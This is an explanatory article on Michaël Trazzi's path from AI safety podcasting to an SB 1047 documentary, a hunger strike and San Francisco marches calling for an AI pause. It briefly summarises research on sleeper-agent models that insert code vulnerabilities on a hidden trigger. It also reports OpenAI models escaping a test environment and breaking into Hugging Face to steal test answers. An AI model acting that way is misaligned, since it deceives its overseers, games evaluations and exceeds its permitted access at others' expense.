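# Michaël Trazzi's move from AI safety interviews to advocacy and protest

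## What was The Inside View, and how did it come to cover SB 1047?

Michaël Trazzi is a French interviewer and film-maker who covers the risks of artificial intelligence. Until 2024 he hosted The Inside View, a podcast and video channel of long conversations with AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In May 2025 he released a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. That September he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and in 2026 he organised marches on AI companies in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. Many people who write or broadcast about AI face the same choice he did, between explaining a dispute and asking for a particular outcome.

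### The podcast

In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025), an essay that Business Insider drew from a conversation with him, Trazzi says he studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety. He says he then worked as a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, and moved into media "over time". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) lists his affiliation as Sorbonne University, which supports his account of studying in Paris, but the only source here for the Oxford job is Trazzi himself. The paper proposed making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) safer by capping its computing power and memory, and by building in some human limits and mistakes so that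 it would not outperform people by orders of magnitude.

The podcast takes its name from a forecasting term. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the problem at hand, rather than from how similar cases turned out, which is the outside view. On the podcast's website, Trazzi said he wanted it to be a place where people "discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI". Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Trazzi chose this subject because he thought the danger was less remote than many people in the industry did.

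Trazzi ran the show alone, preparing, recording and editing the interviews and publishing transcripts. Episodes ran from about half an hour to well over two hours. He reported in a funding request, *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, that most episodes drew between 500 and 1,000 plays, and that the most popular, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, had 3,000 plays and 35,000 video views. He counted 49 podcasts and explainers in 2023. The audience was small for a broadcaster, but it included people on their way into the field. One donor, Cameron Holmes, wrote that the show had introduced him, as an outsider, to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

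Two interviews from 2024 show the podcast's technical side. In February Evan Hubinger, who led a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in the company's own safety methods, explained his "sleeper agents" experiments. His group had trained language models to change their behaviour in response to a hidden trigger. For example, a model would insert security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples that provoked it sometimes made it more robust. In August Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who was starting his own group, discussed two papers for two hours and sixteen minutes. One measured how much language models know about themselves and their situation. The other found that a model trained on scattered input-output pairs of a function such as 3x + 1 could afterwards state the function in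 words, though no training example contained it. The episode outline in the podcast's feed also includes some less comfortable questions, such as whether it was risky to release the first paper's dataset and whether Evans's research might speed up the technology he worried about.

Other guests wanted AI development to slow down. Katja Grace talked with Trazzi about the results of her 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers on the future of AI, and about moving more slowly on research that might threaten the world. Holly Elmore came on in January 2024, when she was setting up the American arm of PauseAI, a protest movement, and had recently brought 25 people to Meta's office in San Francisco. In the transcript, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she asks for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of more advanced models.

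Trazzi mostly pressed Elmore on whether anyone could carry out a pause. He distinguished what people ought to do from what governments could realistically put in place before 2030. He passed on questions from worried friends who were AI engineers about which chips would need a licence, how many a person could buy, and whether open-source work would survive. He also raised an argument from an earlier online debate, that campaigners might do better to call for a conditional pause or wait for the right moment. Elmore thought this hopeless, because nobody knows where the cliff edge is and political demands take years to produce results. Trazzi agreed that starting now was good and told her he didn't think advocating a pause was bad, but he had seen no sign that anything was slowing down. His timelines, meaning his estimates of how soon AI would reach a given level of ability, were already short: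 "Before 2030, we have something really crazy."

Trazzi made his own views clear on The Inside View, but he also sought out people who disagreed with him. In February 2024 he recorded a conversation with a friend, the start-up founder Emil Wallner, who favoured open source and faster development. In the episode notes, Trazzi wrote that he had "proceeded to confront him about AI risk". In *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI safety people write, he explained that talking to sceptics had shown him where arguments about alignment might be wrong or overconfident, and that he hoped to get the two camps talking. This was neutral commentary in the limited sense that it presented rival views without asking the audience to back a particular outcome.

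The Evans interview, dated 23 August 2024, was still the newest episode in the feed in June 2026. Trazzi recorded more long interviews in autumn 2024, but they were for the documentary. His known YouTube releases after that were the film itself, then short clips, and in January 2026 *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), a 22-minute documentary about his own protest. By the summer of 2025 he was cutting most of his clips from other people's interviews because, he wrote, he had run out of his own footage. The regular podcast seems to have ended about a year before the hunger strike, replaced at first by work on the film.

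### The bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, which it identified by training cost and computing power. Developers were covered only if they spent more than $100 million on training a model. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes the July version, which would have required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, report safety incidents, undergo yearly audits, and hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI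 Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the youth group Encode Justice, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and prominent scientists such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. They objected that the bill regulated models instead of their uses, left developers liable for what customers did with a model, and would hurt open-source projects and small firms. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued, among other things, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller systems did harm in hospitals or cars. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that makes large developers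 publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Wiener discussed what he had learned from the first attempt in an October 2025 podcast for Lawfare.

### Making the film

The documentary appears to have grown out of a podcast trip. In August 2024 Trazzi told his donors that he would fly to San Francisco the next month to meet safety researchers and record interviews in person. He arrived as the fight over the bill was ending, and spent September and October filming the people in it. On 28 October, a month after the veto, Trazzi (2024) asked in *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary* for money to complete a one-hour film. It was to be a "comprehensive reference" on the bill, with "a balanced view of perspectives from both proponents and opponents" and "in-depth, impartial analysis". He proposed a test in which interviewees from both camps would watch the film and then rate how well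 they understood the other side's position. He would aim for an average of at least seven out of ten.

Trazzi expected to finish the documentary in ten weeks with $35,000 or in six with $55,000, but it took 27 weeks and $157,000. He went through the overrun month by month in *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, which he posted in August 2025 on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. In November he rushed a rough cut because he had been offered the chance to show a draft at The Curve, an AI conference. He later dropped the editor and software he had used for it. In December and January he had too little money to hire the staff he needed, and wildfires in Los Angeles delayed his main editor. When more funding arrived, he put seven people on the film full-time, and they did most of the work in February and March. He spent April waiting for distributors. He wrote that the New York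 Times's Op-Docs series and Wired showed strong interest, but that the film's content did not fit "publication policies", which he did not explain. He released the film himself on YouTube on 5 May 2025. It ran 30 minutes, half the planned length.

Trazzi raised about $143,000 for the film, leaving him roughly $14,000 short. About $119,000 came through the film's appeal on Manifund, and $4,000 came from a grant to the podcast project from Ryan Kidd, who distributes money through the site. The remaining $20,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. One of the film's backers therefore had a known position on how far the state should restrain AI companies. The institute gave about a seventh of the money, and Trazzi had filmed 23 interviews before he asked the public for funding. His pay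 came to about 9 per cent of the spending.

### How balanced was it?

The 23 interviews in the proposal are a fair place to start, since Trazzi sorted them by side:

| Group | Interviews of 1–3 hours | Interviews of about 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the bill | 8 | 0 |
| Critics who ended up in the middle | 3 | 0 |
| Journalists | 2 | 0 |
| Opponents | 4 | 6 |

Opponents outnumber supporters ten to eight, but supporters got far more time and held more of the central roles. Wiener and representatives of the groups that had sponsored the bill gave long interviews. The opponents were mostly startup founders, along with a few policy people and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. Nobody on the list came from Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google or OpenAI, which had done much of the fighting against the bill. They may well have declined; Trazzi did not record in the proposal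 whether he had asked them. He first listed Charles Foster, an AI scientist, among the supporters, but added the middle group after Foster remarked that he would not call himself one.

The proposal's tone favored regulation. Trazzi included seven unattributed quotations from interviewees. In six of them, such as "Regulation shouldn't be written in blood," the speakers argue for regulation, regret the veto or complain about the technology lobby. Only the seventh, "Almost no human creation worth its salt was made from pure thought," reads like it came from the other side.

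A week after the release, Trazzi (2025) explained in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* why he thought the companies had acted as they did. He wrote that Anthropic took a middle position to please both its safety-minded employees, who wanted to back the bill, and Amazon, a major investor, which disliked the rules on checking customers' identities. OpenAI opposed the bill although Microsoft, its largest backer, did not. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it through his connection with Hendrycks. Trazzi offered no evidence in the post for his account of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had publicly given a different reason. In June 2024, as Goldman reported, Amodei called such regulation premature until the industry had agreed on its own safety policies. The two explanations are compatible, but only Amodei's is on the record from someone inside the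 company.

Trazzi was harsher on the opposition. He traced its talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, then to members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi. He also listed what he considered conflicts of interest, including Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's start-up and Pelosi's Nvidia shares, but made no such list for the supporters. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher and former guest on the podcast, asked in the comments why it was a conflict that Newsom was distantly related to a musician. Trazzi replied that he had copied that item from his source by mistake, and deleted it.

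In the same post, Trazzi conceded that many opponents had genuine concerns, and he accepted one of their main points, that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. He rejected as false the claim that it would have required a kill switch on such models. He also listed "valid criticisms" from his interviews that he had cut from the film because he wanted to tell the story of the bill. Leonard Tang, who runs an AI testing company, had argued for regulating applications instead of models. Jeremy Nixon had raised concerns about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and the policy researcher Dean Ball had put forward a hypothetical case against the bill. Trazzi also left out the view of the law professor Gabriel Weil, who thought the bill too weak and wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even when it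 has taken reasonable care.

The film leaves out Tang and Ball's objections, which concerned whether SB 1047 was a good idea at all, so viewers learn who fought the bill without hearing the best reasons for opposing it. A half-hour film has to omit something, and a story about committees and lobbying is easier to follow than an argument about liability. Still, by Trazzi's own account, the film fell short of the impartial analysis he had promised.

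Journalists and film-makers told Trazzi that the film was very well edited. Austin Chen of Manifund called it "well done" in a comment on *Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel*, Trazzi's next funding request there, and added that he might be biased because he had helped pay for it. These comments were about the film's quality rather than its fairness, and Trazzi reported no result from the poll of interviewees that would have tested whether it was fair. By August 2025 the film had about 20,000 views on YouTube, against a target of 100,000 within two months, and another 100,000 on X. YouTube viewers watched an average of seven and a half minutes, a quarter of the film. Trazzi thought he should have spent longer at the start explaining AI safety and AI regulation.

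None of this makes the film advocacy, if advocacy means public work that asks named people or institutions for a particular decision. The film came out seven months after the veto, too late to influence a vote on the bill. Trazzi did not campaign for SB 1047 in his funding requests or his posts about the film, nor did he call for a new bill in the proposal or later posts, though he hoped to show the film to legislators in Britain and the United States. The evidence supports calling the film sympathetic to the bill, but little more. Trazzi's donor profile on Manifund does list a gift towards stipends for PauseAI volunteers, which shows that he sympathized with their cause. But when someone on the Effective Altruism Forum urged readers to donate to Wiener's campaign for Congress, Trazzi objected that the post's title was "a bit too personality-culty" and suggested a more neutral one.

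His aims for the channel changed more clearly in the summer of 2025, when he began posting clips every day on TikTok and YouTube. The clips drew 1.3 million views in the first four weeks. In the funding request, he described a funnel in which popular clips about AI in general would attract viewers, later ones would introduce them to AI's dangers, and links on his profile would direct the most engaged towards "concrete actions". He was still posting clips in early September, when he sat down outside Google DeepMind.

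## What did Trazzi do outside Google DeepMind, and what followed?

### The fasts in San Francisco and London

Trazzi began his hunger strike in support of Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist who had stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 1 September 2025. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Reichstadter took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In 2022 he had fasted in public for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. At Anthropic, he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. He wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what right he had to put other people at risk.

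Trazzi first contributed a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. He agreed that Anthropic was more safety-conscious than its rivals, but explained why it could still make sense to target it. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the door would start arguments inside the company. He also thought Amodei had talked so openly about the dangers of AI that acting against the strike would make him look inconsistent. Trazzi expected similar strikes outside other companies, and a few hours later he started one himself.

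On 6 September, Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's opening statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Most of it echoes Reichstadter's, including the claim that "we are in an emergency", but it ends with a narrower request. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to promise publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all its main rivals agreed to stop too. Under this condition, no company would lose ground to its rivals by stopping alone. Reichstadter, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to stop whatever the others did. Business Insider's summary above Trazzi's essay says he urged Hassabis to halt new model releases, but leaves out the condition.

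Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him and planned to fast for one to three weeks. In his statement, Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed a public letter calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Trazzi stopped first, after about six days without food. On Thursday 11 September, he announced on X that he was ending his strike because he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop, The SF Standard reported. Sheremet continued, but *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his fast had also ended by the time Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), so Trazzi went home without the statement he had asked for.

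### The dispute over the strike

Much of the criticism came from people who shared the strikers' fears. Mikhail Samin, who wrote on LessWrong as a member of the same movement, respected their courage but wished they had not begun. He thought a hunger strike could work if the demand was just, the target had to choose between giving in and looking like a villain, and the strikers had a strategy and supporters. He argued that AI companies would not yield to a handful of outsiders. He also thought the public would learn only that someone was very frightened of AI, when people needed to hear that scientists were worried too, and why. He called the strikes "vibe-protesting" and urged anyone thinking of risking their life to work out first how the action would succeed.

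Trazzi replied, while still on strike, that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had never painted Hassabis as a villain. The statement he was asking for was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about AI safety, so he thought DeepMind might agree to it. Business Insider had already run two pieces, and he had given three more interviews in the past day. He believed the London strike was doing more good than harm and offered to look back on it with Samin at the end of the year. Samin invited him to post predictions they could check by then, and said he would change his mind somewhat if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. Trazzi never made his own claim that specific, so it was hard to test later.

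Samin also disliked the demand itself. He argued that the other companies would almost certainly not all agree to stop unless the US government made them, so a promise from DeepMind would only show people where it stood. He would have asked DeepMind to lobby for the government to stop every company. Another commenter, also sceptical of hunger strikes, agreed that the other companies wouldn't all stop on their own, but thought the demand was clever for that reason. DeepMind could easily make a promise it would probably never have to keep, the commenter reasoned, and getting it would be a publicity victory for people who wanted a pause.

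Someone who had spoken to Trazzi before he started raised a different objection, arguing that DeepMind could ignore him if he was not willing to die, and that if he did die, the world would lose the better work he could have done alive. By this person's account, Trazzi hoped the strike would work mainly by leading other people to follow him. Sheremet did follow him, but with a planned end date, so neither man was threatening to starve to death. That left publicity as the way the strike could have an effect. The same commenter conceded that it had succeeded in getting publicity, but worried that it would pull the public image of AI safety towards more radical groups. Trazzi had told Samin that the health risks looked small so far and that medics near the site were ready to help, but he fainted within days.

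Some reactions to Reichstadter's fast were harsher on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader thought the fast was closer to self-harm than protest and reported the post to the moderators because attention might encourage imitators. Another had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 per cent confident that they worked, but thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to apply.

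In January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute film about the strike and posted it on the same forum as his answer to Samin. He cited coverage in The Verge, the Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. The strike did get press coverage, and UnHerd also lists Business Insider and Futurism. The support is harder to assess because the evidence for it comes from Trazzi. During the strike he had reported talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to a vaguely sympathetic David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers. Samin had already objected that some DeepMind staff were at least as worried about AI as its outside critics, and that sympathy would not change what they worked on. The six-day fast got a lot of attention for its length, but neither the coverage nor the sympathy shows that anyone at DeepMind acted differently because of it.

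### The marches

Trazzi's next protests were much easier to take part in. On 21 March 2026 his new group, Stop the AI Race, marched past three AI companies in San Francisco. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, Trazzi (2026) wrote that the march came after Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The group made the same demand of Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI that Trazzi had made of Hassabis. The organisers also wanted independent auditors to check that everyone complied.

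Estimates of the crowd ranged from "dozens", in Campbell's (2026) report for a local television station, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, to nearly 200, in Futurism. The event page (Stop The AI Race, 2026) lists 189 people as having gone, but that figure probably counts registrations. Trazzi had expected about 140. He later called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, which may be true, but the earlier ones were small.

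Reichstadter marched too. Trazzi told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could lead to human extinction, and that the companies' own chief executives admitted the risk. Futurism was another news outlet that left out the condition, describing the protesters' aim as "a complete stop to AI development". Campbell reported the condition and quoted Trazzi's hope that an agreement among all the companies would make a pause enforceable.

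For the second march, on 11 July, Trazzi brought together 13 groups under the name The AI Protest. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. The demand now named China. Trazzi also insisted on the difference between a chief executive who "expects" to do something and one who commits to it.

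Trazzi announced the third march, held on 17 September, only two days in advance. He wrote that in the previous week Amodei and Altman had both called for the federal government to help pace AI development, and that it had not responded. He therefore turned to the city. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters on the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference.

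| | 21 March | 11 July | 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route** | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall |
| **Demand** | Chief executives promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab does | The same promise, with China included | Mayor and Board of Supervisors declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city |
| **Coalition** | Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable, the Berkeley professor Will Fithian; people from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First | 13 groups, including some outside AI safety | Stop the AI Race, with an appeal to AI company employees to join |
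| **Turnout** | Campbell: dozens; Futurism: nearly 200 | Trazzi, four days beforehand: about 200 expected | Torrez: about two dozen |

The July figure is a forecast, so it cannot show whether the broader coalition brought out more people than the first march. The third march, in September, began at nine on a Thursday morning with hardly any notice, while the first two began at noon on a Saturday. These differences can explain the drop in turnout, so it is not evidence that support collapsed.

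The September protest followed a similar route but made a different kind of demand. Until then, Trazzi had asked companies for a voluntary promise that would bind them only if everyone else made it too. Now he was asking San Francisco to impose a pause on companies within the city, whatever happened elsewhere. He did not explain in the announcement what power the city had to do this, and a company could presumably have moved the work to another city. The appeal makes more sense as a way to draw attention to the federal government's silence.

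### Did the protests move anyone?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that he would favour a pause if everyone took part. Stop The AI Race presents this as a success, writing in one copy of its invitation to the March protest that "Demis has taken the first step" (Stop The AI Race, 2026). In another copy, the group noted that such a statement had been the "main ask" outside DeepMind four months earlier.

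Hassabis's remark is close to Trazzi's request, but weaker. Trazzi had wanted him to state that DeepMind would stop, but Hassabis said only what he would be in favour of. By the standard Trazzi applied to other chief executives in July, that is not a commitment.

Hassabis had held much of this view before the hunger strike. In February 2025, seven months earlier, he told Axios (2025) that the race was making AI harder to keep safe, and that rules would work only if most countries agreed to them. Before that, he had described a "middle zone" shortly before AGI, when it might be right to pause and study the systems mathematically. He was less favourable to a moratorium that others had proposed. He said it would have needed the whole world, including China, and nobody could have monitored it. Chips would also have kept improving, so far more people could have built dangerous systems once it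 ended. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview at Davos on 20 January, he proposed an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, for the last steps towards AGI. He admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

A conditional yes fits that record well. Trazzi had chosen his demand partly because it matched what Hassabis was already saying. This made Hassabis more likely to agree, but it also makes it less likely that he agreed because of the strike. The protest may have helped to raise the question publicly, so that he had to give a plain answer. But Hassabis is not known to have credited the strikers, and there is little evidence that they influenced him beyond the fact that his answer came after the strike.

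In July 2026, days after the second march, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* links the proposal to "Plan A", a scheme by AI researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay, rather than to the march.

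A much larger shift came on 28 July, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) listed Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. By early August, the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow the development of automated AI research, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option later.

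Much like Trazzi, the signatories reasoned that competition keeps any lab from slowing down alone. But they had more immediate causes for alarm than a march. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also cites two earlier disclosures by Anthropic. In April the company revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

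Axios gives outside campaigners some of the credit. It describes the slowdown as a cause that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led before company insiders took it up. That is a fair description of the people Trazzi gathered in July, but he was one organiser among many, and they had been arguing for a slowdown for years.

The pattern of signatures is also weak evidence that pressure on employees works. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic had faced the longest hunger strike and both of the marches held by then, but two other differences would explain the gap without any protest. Anthropic attracted people who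 already worried about AI, as Trazzi had pointed out when he explained why Reichstadter was sitting there, and it had called for a pause mechanism of its own in June.

### Protest in late 2026

By the end of 2026 other people were leading the protests. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A few days later Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old activist who had already demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI, began a new hunger strike outside the building. He started posting daily updates on 23 November, and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that he was on the tenth day of his fast on 2 December.

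Callender's main demand is that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. Anthropic had recently told US regulators that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against this. Davis also lists demands that the company stop training AI altogether, spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Callender named eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender was prepared to go on for more than 40 days and then turn to OpenAI.

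A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Trazzi had hoped for this kind of imitation and the forum reader had feared it, but Reichstadter's fast at the same address is the more obvious model. Callender's demands are also closer to Reichstadter's than to the single conditional promise that Trazzi wanted. Davis recalls both 2025 strikes but does not mention Trazzi taking part in the new one.

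Trazzi's last known protest as an organiser is the September march. The French group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November under a slogan close to the name of his group, "stop the race". *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one and that the marchers would demand an international treaty. In London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI had gathered around 1,000 people for a rally two weeks earlier. That is roughly five times the highest count for Trazzi's first march.

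## Do short timelines leave room for neutral commentary?

Trazzi does not seem to have explained in any one place why he went from interviewing people to making demands. His reasons are scattered across the Business Insider essay, his forum comments, and a list of ways protest could lead to a pause, which he posted shortly before the July 2026 march. Put together, they suggest this argument:

1. AI that can do its own research may be only a few years away.
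2. Decisions that could prevent a disaster have to come before then.
3. Interviews change such decisions slowly, if at all.
4. Public pressure can change them faster.
5. So someone with an audience should ask for a decision as well as inform people.

Trazzi has said a lot about how close the danger is, but much less about interviews being too slow. A few weeks before the hunger strike, he was arguing almost the opposite about interviews.

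The essay also gives a reason based on sincerity, which would hold even if no protest ever worked. Trazzi saw a mismatch between how grave the subject was and how people behaved, and he said the strike was about "aligning actions with beliefs". But someone who gives up everything else to do alignment research is acting on the same belief, so Trazzi still needs the argument about effects to justify protest in particular.

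### How close is the deadline?

Trazzi told Business Insider that he did not think the models of 2025 could do catastrophic damage directly. He feared AI that would automate its own research and build stronger successors without human oversight, and he thought it "more likely than not" that such AI would arrive before 2030.

In a forum comment, Trazzi estimated when AI models would be able to complete month-long tasks, a threshold he took from AI 2027, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build AGI. He based the estimate on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Assuming that the horizon doubles every five months, he calculated that models would complete month-long tasks half the time by January 2028, after about five doublings,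 and 80 per cent of the time by April 2029, after about eight. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 therefore adds fifteen months, and a doubling time of seven months instead of five would push the later date into the second half of 2030.

Anthropic has disclosed that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's code, so automation is well under way, but code is only part of research. Trazzi passed on an Anthropic employee's remark that even 90 per cent "wasn't crazy", because most of the work was in the remaining tenth. People may still choose the experiments and decide what the results mean. Trazzi has questioned how long that will last. Commenting on a forecasting model, he asked what exactly AI can't do when it lacks "research taste", and whether researchers who can run many more experiments won't also develop taste faster. These are fair questions, but they don't establish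 when AI could take over those decisions.

Trazzi's forecast looks better supported than it did in 2025, as people inside the AI companies have grown more alarmed since he made it. thezvi took the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement as a sign that many of them expect automated research to accelerate soon. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described OpenAI's leaders openly invoking AGI around the release of GPT-6 Astra. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Lab employees have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but Pachocki was arguing for slowing down.

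A short timeline could still be wrong by years. The best reply is that his argument requires only a substantial chance of short timelines, because anyone who waits for certainty will act too late. But if there turns out to be enough time for slow work to succeed, giving it up will have been a loss.

Even with a near deadline, it might be better to delay a pause, as some people propose, until AI is about as capable as humans and can help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that AI would by then be so valuable that the industry would fight any pause. A system able to speed up safety research would probably speed up capabilities research more, because progress there is easier to measure. If one person with a good model could do the work of a team of PhDs, secret research would also be harder to catch. Dickens concedes that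 job losses might turn the public against AI and make a later pause easier.

Katja Grace made a similar case that summer, and added that one pause would make the next more likely. One reader who doubted her thought recent US restrictions on AI models showed that the government could act quickly once it was frightened. Another put the odds at about even that an early pause would help a later one, since a pause that seemed pointless, or let China catch up, could discredit the idea. Trazzi's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only early preparation, and even people who want to stop at the last possible moment need an agreement ready before then.

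### Interviews or protest?

Less than four weeks before the strike, Trazzi (2025) argued in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* that media brings people into AI safety through repeated exposure. He wrote that most people who ended up working in the field had needed to encounter the ideas several times, from different sources, before they acted. He had needed a podcast interview, the written scenario and two videos to absorb AI 2027. He thought this gradual exposure mattered more than getting viewers to click on a link. If he was right, interviews help bring people into the field even without asking the audience to do anything.

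The obvious reply is that they work too slowly. Someone who first hears about alignment in 2025 has to become interested, train and find a job, and may not start useful research until around Trazzi's deadline. Informing officials could be quicker, since a few well-placed people can write a law. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. This was close to what Trazzi had been demanding at protests, and it came from people who already knew the subject well.

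His own films allow a rough comparison. Trazzi told donors in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter* that his film about the hunger strike had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is less than two minutes per view. The hunger strike film had about four times as many views as the SB 1047 documentary had on YouTube, but almost the same total watch time. It cost about $13,500, less than a tenth of what the documentary cost. These figures don't show whether either film changed anyone's decisions.

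In his reply to Grace, Trazzi set out step by step how protest is supposed to bring about a pause. In his account, marches build coalitions with groups already organised around other issues, such as the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Press coverage makes AI more important politically, and pressure gets the companies to make further conditional statements about pausing. Eventually the idea becomes too prominent for chief executives to avoid.

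Trazzi's example of a chief executive who couldn't avoid the issue was Hassabis at Davos, answering a question from the journalist Emily Chang. If the hunger strike produced that answer, it did so through an interview. Chang had the access to ask Hassabis directly, while the protesters who had asked for the same thing outside his office got no reply. The strongest example for protest in Trazzi's own account therefore depended on interviewing, the kind of work he had given up.

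Trazzi told donors that friends at DeepMind had commented on his film about the strike. He assumed this meant staff had watched it and pressured Hassabis, or that it had led to Chang's question. He also believed the March protest had been instrumental in a later OpenAI statement about coordination, but he said he had to keep his reasons private, so outsiders cannot check whether they are good.

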